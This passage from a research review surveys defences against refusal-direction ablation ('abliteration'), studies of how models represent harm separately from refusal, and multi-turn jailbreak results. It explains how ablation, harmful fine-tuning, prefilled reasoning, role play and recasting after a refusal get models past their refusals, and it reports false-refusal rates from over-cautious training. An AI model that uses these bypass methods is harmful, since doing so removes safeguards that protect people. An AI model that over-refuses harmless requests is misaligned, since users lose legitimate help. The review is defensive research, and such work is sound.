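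But an attacker who removed both directions would turn every request into (0, 0), and the model would stop refusing. A defence that survives the removal of one direction might therefore fail against an attack that removes several.

### Training on extended refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write an extended refusal to each of 4,289 harmful prompts, with a neutral overview of the topic, the refusal itself and a brief ethical rationale, in that order. When asked about faking email addresses for phishing, for example, the model explains what email spoofing is, declines to help, and says that phishing leads to fraud and identity theft.

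The team mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the combined data. They computed a new set of refusal directions for each model and removed the one that suppressed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. They tested the models on 550 harmful questions, and another model judged the replies. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

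| Model | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after | Coherent replies after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusals | 100% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
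| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Ablation lowered the refusal rate by 78 to 80 percentage points in the ordinary models and by 3 to 9 in the trained ones. It also did more damage to two of the trained models, lowering MMLU scores by about 5 points on Llama and the smaller Qwen. The smaller Qwen also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. This damage helps the defender, because the attacker ends up with a less capable model that still mostly refuses. The training itself lowered MMLU scores by about 1 point.

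The refusal figures may be somewhat too high. The judge sorted replies only into safe and unsafe, so an incoherent reply could count as a refusal. Even if all the ablated Llama's incoherent replies were counted this way, about 82% of its replies would still be both safe and coherent. A reply that gave the topic overview and then stopped could also count as a refusal. It would give the user no harmful help, but what survived ablation would be the overview rather than a refusal. A second automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, gave refusal rates of 90.4%, 94.6% and 89.3%, but it also sorts replies only into safe and unsafe.

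Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure false refusals. The two Qwen models refused harmful questions more often after the training, and they may have refused harmless ones more often too.

### Did the explanation make the difference?

The ordinary Llama-2 already gives reasons when it refuses, so the table does not really compare terse refusals with reasoned ones. In the examples that Abu Shairah and colleagues print, the model opens with "I cannot provide" and then mentions illegal activity and the importance of respecting privacy. Ablation still removed most of its refusals, so giving reasons after the refusal statement was evidently not enough to protect them.

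The study has no model trained on the same prompts with terse refusals, so other differences between the extended-refusal models and the ordinary ones could explain the result. The extended-refusal models had more safety training, and their refusals come later in the answer, are longer, and open in more varied ways.

More safety training alone probably explains little of the extended-refusal results. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models further training on refusals to 2,000 harmful requests. Ablation attacks then succeeded 83.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, down from 92.5%, and 73.3% on Llama-2-7B, down from 90.4%. On Gemma-7B the rate fell only from 78.9% to 77.5%. The extended-refusal training used about twice as many harmful prompts, but doubling these gains would still fall far short of its results.

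The position of the refusal is a more plausible cause. The attack computes its direction from activations near the end of the prompt, when an ordinary model is about to write "I cannot" but an extended-refusal model is about to describe the topic, much as it would for a harmless question. In the extended-refusal model, the refusal signal may not show up clearly until after the overview. If so, the training may have moved the signal to a position the attack doesn't measure, without spreading it over more directions. Computing the direction from activations just before the refusal statement would help distinguish these explanations.

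Recovery training teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening. It provides some evidence about late refusals without requiring longer explanations. Two teams have tested it under ablation and got very different results.

| Tested in | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fail-Closed Alignment* | Llama-2-7B | 66.5% | 1.0% |
| *Fail-Closed Alignment* | Llama-3-8B | 92.0% | 2.0% |
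| *Fail-Closed Alignment* | Gemma-2-2B | 91.0% | 1.5% |
| *Fail-Closed Alignment* | Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 77.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 77.4% |

Differences in false refusals may partly explain the disagreement. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, the three models that recovery training protected answered only 26% to 40% of XSTest's harmless questions, while Gemma-2-9B, which it barely protected, answered all of them. Xie and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B also over-refused far less than the three protected models, wrongly refusing 20% of harmless questions from a partly different set. The strong protection may therefore have come from training that made the models refuse almost anything suspicious. The same could be true of extended refusals, but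 we can't tell without their false refusal rates.

Varied openings could also help, as they did in Labunets's experiment with the first words of refusals. An extended refusal opens with its topic, so its first words change with the request. Terse refusals with varied openings might gain some of the same protection. None of these studies separates the effect of length from that of reasons by comparing long refusals that give reasons with equally long ones that don't.

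Abu Shairah and colleagues support their explanation by measuring the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation shrank this distance by 37.8% in the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 13.4% in the extended-refusal version. Their Llama results fit this explanation less well. After ablation, the distance was 83.3 in the ordinary model and 61.0 in the extended-refusal model, yet the ordinary model refused far less often. Distances in two different models are hard to compare, but the ordinary Llama clearly still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones after ablation.

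A better test could use Kim and Kim's models, which differ only in the wording of their training refusals. Ablating all three versions would show whether a rationale protects refusals. A fourth version, trained on topic overviews followed by terse refusals, would separate the effect of the overview from that of the rationale.

### Redundancy without longer refusals

Xie and colleagues get similar protection on two of three models without changing the wording of refusals. Their method, DeepRefusal, trains a model to refuse while randomly removing its refusal direction:

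h′ = h − Q M (r̂ · h) r̂

Here h is an activation, Q is a random switch for each layer, and M is a random switch for each token within it. Each switch is on with probability p, so at p = 0.5 the method removes the direction from about a quarter of the eligible activations. Because the direction may be missing, the model has to learn other ways to refuse.

The team trained the comparison models on the same data, so the refusals are the same in the last two columns below. The figures are attack success rates under ablation.

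| Model | Original | More refusal training | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

DeepRefusal also includes recovery examples, but the success rate stayed at 0.0% when they were left out of the Llama-3 training, so the random removal provided the protection. This is better evidence about the cause than the extended-refusal study's, because the comparison models learned from the same refusals. It shows that a model can become resistant to ablation without longer or better-explained refusals, though it doesn't show that explanations have no effect.

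The method is sensitive to its settings. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with p = 0.3 and 3.3% with p = 0.5 (another table in the paper gives 0.2%). Raising p to 1 stopped all the attacks but increased false refusals from 28.5% to 49.5%. Two variants, one with a separate direction for each layer and one that kept recomputing the direction during training, left attack success above 75%.

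*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* builds redundancy into refusal one direction at a time. The method finds a refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction, removes both, and trains again. The process runs for ten rounds. The original model generates the refusals used for training.

Removing all ten directions from the finished Llama-3-8B raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each round removed only the latest direction, so the model could reuse the earlier ones. Removing all ten from this version raised attack success to 97%. Yet both versions had learned five directions that noticeably increased refusals when added. Having several refusal directions is therefore not enough unless the model can still refuse when some of them are missing.

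The finished model seemed to use only about five of its ten directions on harmful prompts. Jailbreaks weakened these directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack suppressed them all. Across five models and six jailbreaks, the average attack success rate was 1.6%. After training, Llama-3-8B answered 92% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 98%, while Llama-2-7B answered 46%, down from 72%.

The study also retested DeepRefusal and got worse results than its developers had. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time with the usual averaged direction and 37.5% with one found by optimisation. Fail-closed training did better, at 0% and 17.0%. The gap warrants some caution because this was a test of a competing method in a different setup.

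A newer defence makes the refusal direction harder to find in the first place. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separate along the direction:

d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²)

m₁ and m₀ are the average components along r̂ for harmful and harmless prompts, and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. In the first two-number example, the averages were 6.4 and 1.4. If both variances were 1, d would be 25/2 = 12.5. Bringing the averages to within 0.5 of each other would reduce it to 0.125. INSEP trains the model to lower d while continuing to give its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts. The attacker's averages then reveal little about refusal, and removing their difference does little harm to it.

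On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP cut the harm score (from 0 to 1) under standard ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, with no loss on MMLU. Against an automated search for the most effective edit, it cut the score from 0.85 to 0.17. The team also compared seven defences under five attacks on eight models, using an overall score that also penalises incoherent replies, false refusals and lost knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models.

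Training a model to withstand ablation did not always help in these tests. ReFAT, an earlier method that also trains models to refuse with the refusal direction removed, scored below the undefended version of five of the eight models. Brugere and colleagues argue that such methods leave harmful and harmless activations easy to separate, so an attacker can compute a new direction after training.

### Stronger attacks and newer models

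Brugere and colleagues did not test extended refusals, but their survey of earlier defences lists the original extended-refusal study as testing only one kind of removal attack and no competing defences. The 92.7% figure for Llama-2 was therefore measured against the removal of a single direction, the attack a spread-out signal should survive most easily. It is weak evidence of how well extended refusals would withstand attacks that remove several directions or adapt to the defence.

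Their tests also show that a low harm score can be misleading. One defence brought harm close to zero on Llama-3.2-1B, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Another brought harm close to zero on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17% of the model's replies addressed the question. The extended-refusal models were far more coherent, but their false refusal rates are unknown.

Removing refusals can also leave the attacker with a less capable model when refusal is tied to other abilities. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), ablation eliminated OLMo-3's refusals and left its accuracy on moral judgements almost unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of edit lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Training on rationales might strengthen such ties, which would fit the loss of knowledge in two of the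 extended-refusal models under ablation. But Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether a refusal that draws on more of the model's moral knowledge would be harder to remove.

The same study reversed some of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals without removing any direction. When the model's reasoning began with an argument that the request was acceptable, it complied with six of ten harmful requests it had refused before, and with five of ten in a repeat. A defence against ablation might not help against an attacker who can write part of the model's reasoning.

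Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer open models. Whether the newer model resisted refusal removal better depended on the pair, the removal method and the attacker's budget.

An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model instead of removing a direction. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned seven defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps. Their harm scores ended up between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. Even INSEP, which had kept the harm score to 0.15 under the worst ablation attack on this model, gave almost no protection.

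## Does the model represent the wording of a refusal separately from harm?

The open models that researchers have examined represent the wording of a refusal partly separately from harm. The signal that a request is harmful, the signal that the model is about to refuse, and the features that shape the refusal's wording all overlap, but researchers can change one without changing the others to the same degree. These findings come from models that were already trained, so they don't show that a developer can change the wording of training refusals without affecting the model's decisions.

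For a request x, the chance of a refusal with a particular wording w is

P(refuse with wording w | x) = P(refuse | x) × P(w | refuse, x)

If the model settles its wording only after it has decided to refuse, a developer could make refusals terser or more explanatory without changing that decision. The attack success rate on a single request would stay the same, because it depends on whether the model refuses. But the same weights produce both the decision and the wording, so training on new wording can also change the decision. This happened when Kim and Kim varied only the refusal statements and three of their four models refused fewer harmless questions. The decision and the wording are also hard to separate at the start of a reply, because a model that writes "I cannot" is refusing and choosing its words at the same time.

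### Harm and refusal at two points in the prompt

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the fixed formatting tokens that follow it and mark where the reply begins. Removing the formatting tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens.

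The team then compared the models' internal representations of requests they had wrongly accepted or refused. At the last token of the request, wrongly accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but after the formatting tokens they resembled accepted harmless ones. Wrongly refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful ones at the second. The earlier position therefore seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse it.

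Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction the same way as the refusal direction, as a difference of averages, but at the earlier position. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions have different effects. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. They illustrate the results with two requests.

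| Request | Normal answer | Harmfulness direction changed | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement in both rows. The refusal direction produces "No" both times, even in the bomb example, where "No" means the request is harmless. It seems to push the model towards negative words whatever they mean in context.

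A reader commenting on the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised a related objection, that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the "refusal direction" may work at a shallow level, by directly eliciting refusal words, and left open whether models represent the broader idea of declining. If they don't, the direction is partly a direction for wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a clear example in Qwen3-1.7B, though the refusals there concerned missing knowledge rather than safety. Nearly all of them opened with the same phrase about a knowledge cutoff, and a probe trained to detect the refusals had mostly learned to detect that phrase.

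How separate the harm and refusal directions look also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two were most alike around layer 12 and much less alike in the late layers. At layer 27, successful role-play attacks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, while successful attacks that disguised the request as code weakened both. Successful PAIR attacks, which rewrite the request, hid the harm but left the refusal signal active, so an active refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that harm could stay readable without triggering refusal when requests were translated into languages such as Hindi and Swahili.

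A single direction also misses part of the decision to refuse. Kwon gave a small model a weak agreeable opening, after which it refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The best single direction separated refusals from answers with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used all the activations reached 0.85. The gap suggests that the decision is spread over many directions, though 70 requests is a small sample for this kind of estimate.

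### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, first released in February 2026, compares refusals made for different reasons. Its eleven categories include hate speech, help with crimes, requests that treat the model as human, requests too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The team computed a refusal direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using 32 requests the model refused and 32 harmless ones it answered.

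Different samples from the same category gave almost the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 on Gemma. Between categories, the similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero. The safety categories formed one cluster, and refusals based on missing abilities or information formed another.

The team then added each direction while the model responded to 25 harmful requests that it already refused. Another model labeled each reply by its stated reason for refusing: safety or ethics, a limit on the model's abilities, an unclear request, or no reason. A fifth label covered replies that didn't refuse. The table shows the most common label for five of the directions, with its share of replies.

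| Direction taken from | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests treating the model as human | Ability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear, 76% | Unclear, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Ability, 100% | Unclear, 40% | Ability, 84% |
| Help with crimes | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | Safety, 60% | Safety, 84% | Safety, 100% |

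On Gemma, the added direction largely determined the reason the model gave for refusing. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old woman, the model still refused, but it falsely said that it didn't understand and asked for more context. Llama and Qwen often still framed their refusals as a matter of safety, whichever direction the team added.

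Terse refusals were not the most common type in any of the 33 combinations of model and direction. The closest case came from the direction for wrongly refused requests, which made a model repeat several times that it couldn't help before it mentioned a policy. Steering therefore changed which reason the model gave, but the study doesn't identify a direction that controls whether it gives a reason.

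### One trade-off with false refusals

The directions differed but had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The test set had 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of each correctly. On Gemma, every direction raised refusals of harmful requests to between 92% and 100%, and of harmless ones to between 93% and 100%. The directions made the models refuse more but did not make them better at choosing what to refuse, as overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% across all three models.

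A simplified model shows why this can happen. Suppose later layers read the decision from a single direction u, and the model refuses when u · x is above a threshold τ. Adding a category's direction r with strength α changes the condition to

u · x + α(u · r) > τ

Steering adds the same term to every request's score, so it only lowers the threshold. Suppose τ is 4, a disguised harmful request scores 2, and a harmless question about killing a computer process scores 3. Any steering strong enough to make the model refuse the harmful request also makes it refuse the harmless question. Choosing a different r changes how strong the steering must be, and perhaps the wording of the refusal, but it can't reverse the order of the two scores.

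The team used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features, and found support for a shared component. A small core of features appeared across the categories, alongside many features tied to particular subjects or styles, such as short replies saying that the model doesn't understand. Adding the average direction of just ten refusal features produced much the same trade-off.

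Removing directions gave a similar result. Removing a direction averaged over all eleven categories reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14% on Gemma. The single-category figures warrant some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety-style refusals.

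### The stated grounds appear late

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where the reason for a refusal appears. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe. The other two are answerable versions of those prompts.

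The two refusal directions were already similar in the early to middle layers, with peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. The part specific to missing knowledge was weak through most of the network and sharply separated the two kinds of refusal only in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

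This is the best evidence that wording comes after the decision, but it has limits. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63%. That gap was present from the early layers, so the model has some information about the grounds for a refusal long before the last layers. The study also doesn't test whether a model commits to a terse refusal in the same way as to a reasoned one, because both kinds of refusal it compares have grounds.

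### From refusal to deflection on Gemma

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied two categories of prompt in Gemma-2-9B: harmful requests and requests for the model's hidden instructions. At layer 20 of 42, they removed the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely associated with each category. A judge model then classified each reply as a formal refusal, a deflection (which changes the subject or framing without explicitly declining) or neither. Each row below covers only 20 prompts.

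| Requests | Features removed | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | None | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Hidden instructions | Own category | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful | Own category | 70% | 5% | 25% |

For hidden instructions, formal refusals fell from 13 replies to 8, while deflections rose from 7 to 10. The model changed how it declined more than what it disclosed. For harmful requests, five of the six replies that stopped being refusals were not deflections either. The evidence for a shift to deflection therefore comes mainly from hidden instructions and amounts to three replies.

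Removing the harm features at layer 31 replaced some refusals beginning "I cannot provide instructions" with warnings that the request was dangerous. In these replies, the model dropped the refusal statement but kept something like the rationale. Of the 20 replies to harmful requests, three became deflections and two became neither refusals nor deflections.

Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm direction to ten requests for hidden instructions. Safety-related wording rose from 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.1 to 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. Their word list includes phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise comes from stock refusal statements rather than reasons. Switching on harm features also led the model to invent reasons. It called learning Spanish potentially dangerous, much like the earlier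 warning about yoga.

### What interventions on finished models can't show

These experiments show that changing certain activations changes a model's judgement, its refusals or its words. They don't show that the model normally uses separate mechanisms for each, or how training produced them.

*Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a researchers' forum update, reports two Gemma directions that match those in Khindkar and Povarova's experiment. It cautions that these directions could differ in geometry without having different causes. The post tentatively suggests that refusal is fused with other concepts, such as helpfulness and safety, because the training data present them together. It describes the hidden-instructions direction as mostly about vocabulary, while the finished paper concludes that this direction mainly detects the category of request.

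*Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, an earlier post from the same project, reports an angle of 69 degrees between the refusal directions for weapons and fraud in Llama-2-7B, using 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts per topic. Both topics call for a safety refusal, so much of that angle may reflect the topic rather than the wording.

Evidence also conflicts on whether further training changes the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues report that it remained largely unchanged after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, harmful fine-tuning rotated harm-related directions by an average of 54.4 degrees. Both results could be right, because harmful and harmless requests can stay in separate groups while the direction between them rotates. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* suggests that the signal begins before safety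 training, since directions from late pretraining could modestly steer the finished model. Directions from later training stages steered it much more effectively.

Chua and colleagues come closest to changing how training connects harm to refusal while keeping the wording fixed. For each harmful request, their method adds the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and m is a target. The penalty reaches zero only when both signals are strong enough. A similar penalty weakens both signals on harmless requests, and the method applies the same idea while the model writes its reply. The comparison model trained on the same requests and the same refusals without these penalties. Each cell gives the average success rate of four attacks, followed by the false refusal rate on XSTest.

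| Model | Original | Same refusals, ordinary training | Same refusals, signals tied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% / 10.9% | 15.7% / 23.9% | 9.2% / 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2% / 9.1% | 25.7% / 33.9% | 13.3% / 2.6% |

Robustness rose and false refusals fell with no change in the refusal text. The method also keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. Ordinary training did not, and this difference may explain part of the drop in false refusals. The attack that disguises requests as code still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen, probably because it left little harm signal to tie to a refusal.

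## Do explanations help or hurt in long conversations?

Nobody seems to have directly compared how a model behaves after an explained refusal and after a terse one in otherwise identical conversations. The closest studies test the effect of having an earlier refusal in the conversation, not the effect of its wording. Models that reason before each reply are harder to jailbreak over several turns, but the user doesn't have to see that reasoning.

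### Why an explanation could work either way

A refusal stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation. Suppose a model declines to help with counterfeiting and adds that whoever accepts the notes loses money. Five messages later, the user asks an innocent-looking question about paper. The earlier rationale might help the model connect this question with the counterfeiting request. If the model had said only "I can't help with that", it would have to make the connection from the user's words alone.

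The same rationale might also help the user. It adds detail about the topic to the conversation, which could make further questions about it seem normal. It also gives the user a reason to dispute, which a terse refusal does not. If the model says that people would lose money, the user could reply that the notes are props for a film. If the model accepts this, it loses its only stated reason for refusing. Attackers can also learn from a guardrail's messages, but that is separate from an explanation's effect on the model that wrote it.

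### What a model does after refusing

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested a sales technique in which someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for less. The small request was for a single negative opinion, such as which institution of some type deserves a certain criticism. The large request was to rank every such institution, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The model's refusal of the large request stayed in the conversation when the small one was made.

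The table shows how often six of the nine models granted the small request. Each figure comes from 600 conversations, and a reply counted only if two judge models both labeled it compliant.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
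| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Refusing the large request made the Opus models much more willing to grant the small one. It made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less willing, with Gemini's compliance falling from 24.7% to 1.7%. GPT-5 mini's compliance rose slightly, but that could be chance. A harmless opening question lowered compliance in all nine models, so a longer conversation doesn't automatically weaken a model's refusals.

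These requests were for contentious opinions, and the result did not hold for refused requests from public test sets. Most of those were for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant with them after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points.

Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with whatever its last refusal covered. A model that declined because nobody can rank every institution objectively could still give one tentative opinion without contradicting itself, but a model that declined to write a harmful tool would also have to decline a smaller version of it. If so, the stated reason could matter a great deal, because a narrower reason would rule out fewer later requests, though the experiment did not vary the reasons.

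Jordan's study did record whether refusals ended with an offer to do something else. Opus 5 made such an offer in 90.1% of its refusals, and Haiku 4.5 in 66.2%. The small request succeeded more often when the offer already covered it, but this association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the large one. Jordan proposes testing the effect directly by planting the same refusal with and without an offer. It would be just as easy to run the test with and without a rationale.

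Jordan also cites a study of multilingual conversations in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. An early refusal may protect the rest of the conversation, but it is equally possible that models refuse early when a request is easy to recognise as harmful, and would have kept refusing anyway.

In an October 2026 study, *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They found that attacks succeeded more often when refused exchanges were missing from the model's context, but only if the attacker still remembered why earlier attempts had failed. This gives some support to the idea that a refusal works as a reminder, at least for the 2024 models they used. They suggest that providers keep their own record of refused exchanges, which would preserve the reminder whatever the refusal said.

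*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) compared refusal wordings, but in a setting without jailbreaks. A search tool refused a model's query, and the study measured how often the model then declined to answer a question that the tool couldn't support. Across two models that tended to heed such refusals, the rate was 83.7% after an explained refusal, 79.5% after a bare one and 79.4% after an empty result. A direct instruction worked better than the explanation. Another model, Search-R1, almost never declined and searched more instead. So an explanation in the context can make a model slightly more cautious, but these models were reading the tool's refusal, not their own, and no user was arguing against it.

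### How much comes from repeated tries

Many multi-turn attacks may succeed mainly because the attacker gets several tries, rather than because of how the conversation develops. If each of ten messages independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time.

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. If each try instead works 20% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, the average is still 10% per try, but ten tries succeed on only about 45% of goals. The formula therefore gives the highest success rate that independent tries could achieve at a given average rate per try.

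*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% for single-turn attacks and 86% for attacks of up to five turns, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies. Five independent attempts at a 35% success rate would succeed at least once up to 88% of the time, so repetition alone could account for nearly all of the gain. But repetition would reach 88% only if every goal were equally hard, and some are surely harder than others, so the conversation may have contributed too.

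*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks with the same number of turns, retries and sampled strategies. Under these equal limits, some attacks lost much of their advantage, and repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could work about as well as inventing new ones. The method of writing prompts mattered most, while revising them after an unsuccessful reply brought only moderate gains. An attacker is therefore likely to gain only a limited amount from the text of a refusal, at least with these five attacks.

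Other results are harder to explain by repetition. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one try per goal and still found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single prompts. But the single prompts came from a separate attack generator, so the two sets may also have differed in quality. Novikova and colleagues kept the number of tries the same across versions of their attack, and success rates still differed by about 15 percentage points depending on what each side remembered.

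With repeated tries, a small change in a refusal's wording could also matter over a long conversation, even if its effect is too small to notice in a single exchange. Suppose the first try has a 10% chance of success and the model refuses. If its explanation then lowered the chance to 8% on each of the nine remaining tries, overall success would be about 58%. If the explanation raised the chance to 12%, overall success would be about 72%. Detecting such a small effect would take a large experiment.

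### Reasoning under multi-turn attack

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran an attack that explores several conversations in parallel and drops the unpromising ones. He tried it on ten models, with 100 harmful goals for each. The attack succeeded on 97% of goals against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture but reasons before it answers. It took an average of 1.6 turns on the standard model and 17.2 on the thinking one. The attacker sent the thinking model more than twice as many messages, so fewer attempts can't explain the lower rate.

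The comparison covers only one pair of models, which their developer released separately, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the results. Its verdicts matched a separate safety classifier's on 78.8% of 500 sampled conversations, and it labeled replies harmful more often than the classifier did.

Some of Young's highest success rates came from short conversations. Against Mistral Large 3, the attack succeeded on all 100 goals in an average of one turn. When a model complies with the first message, there are no earlier refusals, so the result can't show whether they would have helped.

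*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco's comparison of 15 commercial models, tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning setting off and on. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, from 88.30% to 43.47%, but cut that of single-prompt attacks by only about 30%, from 34.15% to 23.98%. Reasoning may help more in conversations because the model can look back over the whole exchange and notice a harmful goal spread across several turns.

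Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable without them. Its staff also chose many of the prompts because they were known to work. Both points matter more for the overall rates than for the Grok comparison, which used the same tests in both settings.

One of the tested strategies was to recast a request after the model had refused it. The other four, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, were role play, ambiguous context, splitting up the information and gradual escalation. Average success across the 15 models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role play, with recasting in between. For every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 percentage points or more. Conley and Chang did not compare refusals by wording, so we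 can't tell from these rates whether recasting works better after an explained refusal.

Multi-turn attacks succeeded much more often than single prompts against Gemini 3 Pro (73.35% compared with 18.10%), but 34.74 percentage points less often against Amazon's Nova Lite. The single-prompt and multi-turn tests used different prompts, so these gaps don't measure the effect of conversation alone, but they show that a model's single-prompt results are a poor guide to its multi-turn results.

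Neither Young nor Conley and Chang tested whether showing the reasoning to the user makes a model safer, and it may make the model less safe. Young cites an attack that exploited visible reasoning to cut one model's refusal rate from 98% to under 2%. He also saw models surround harmful content with long disclaimers, and rightly counted these responses as successful attacks.

### Two defences called TRACE

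Two unrelated teams each published a multi-turn defence called TRACE in 2026. One trains a model to reason about where the conversation is heading. The other changes how a model learns from single harmful requests, without using any conversations.

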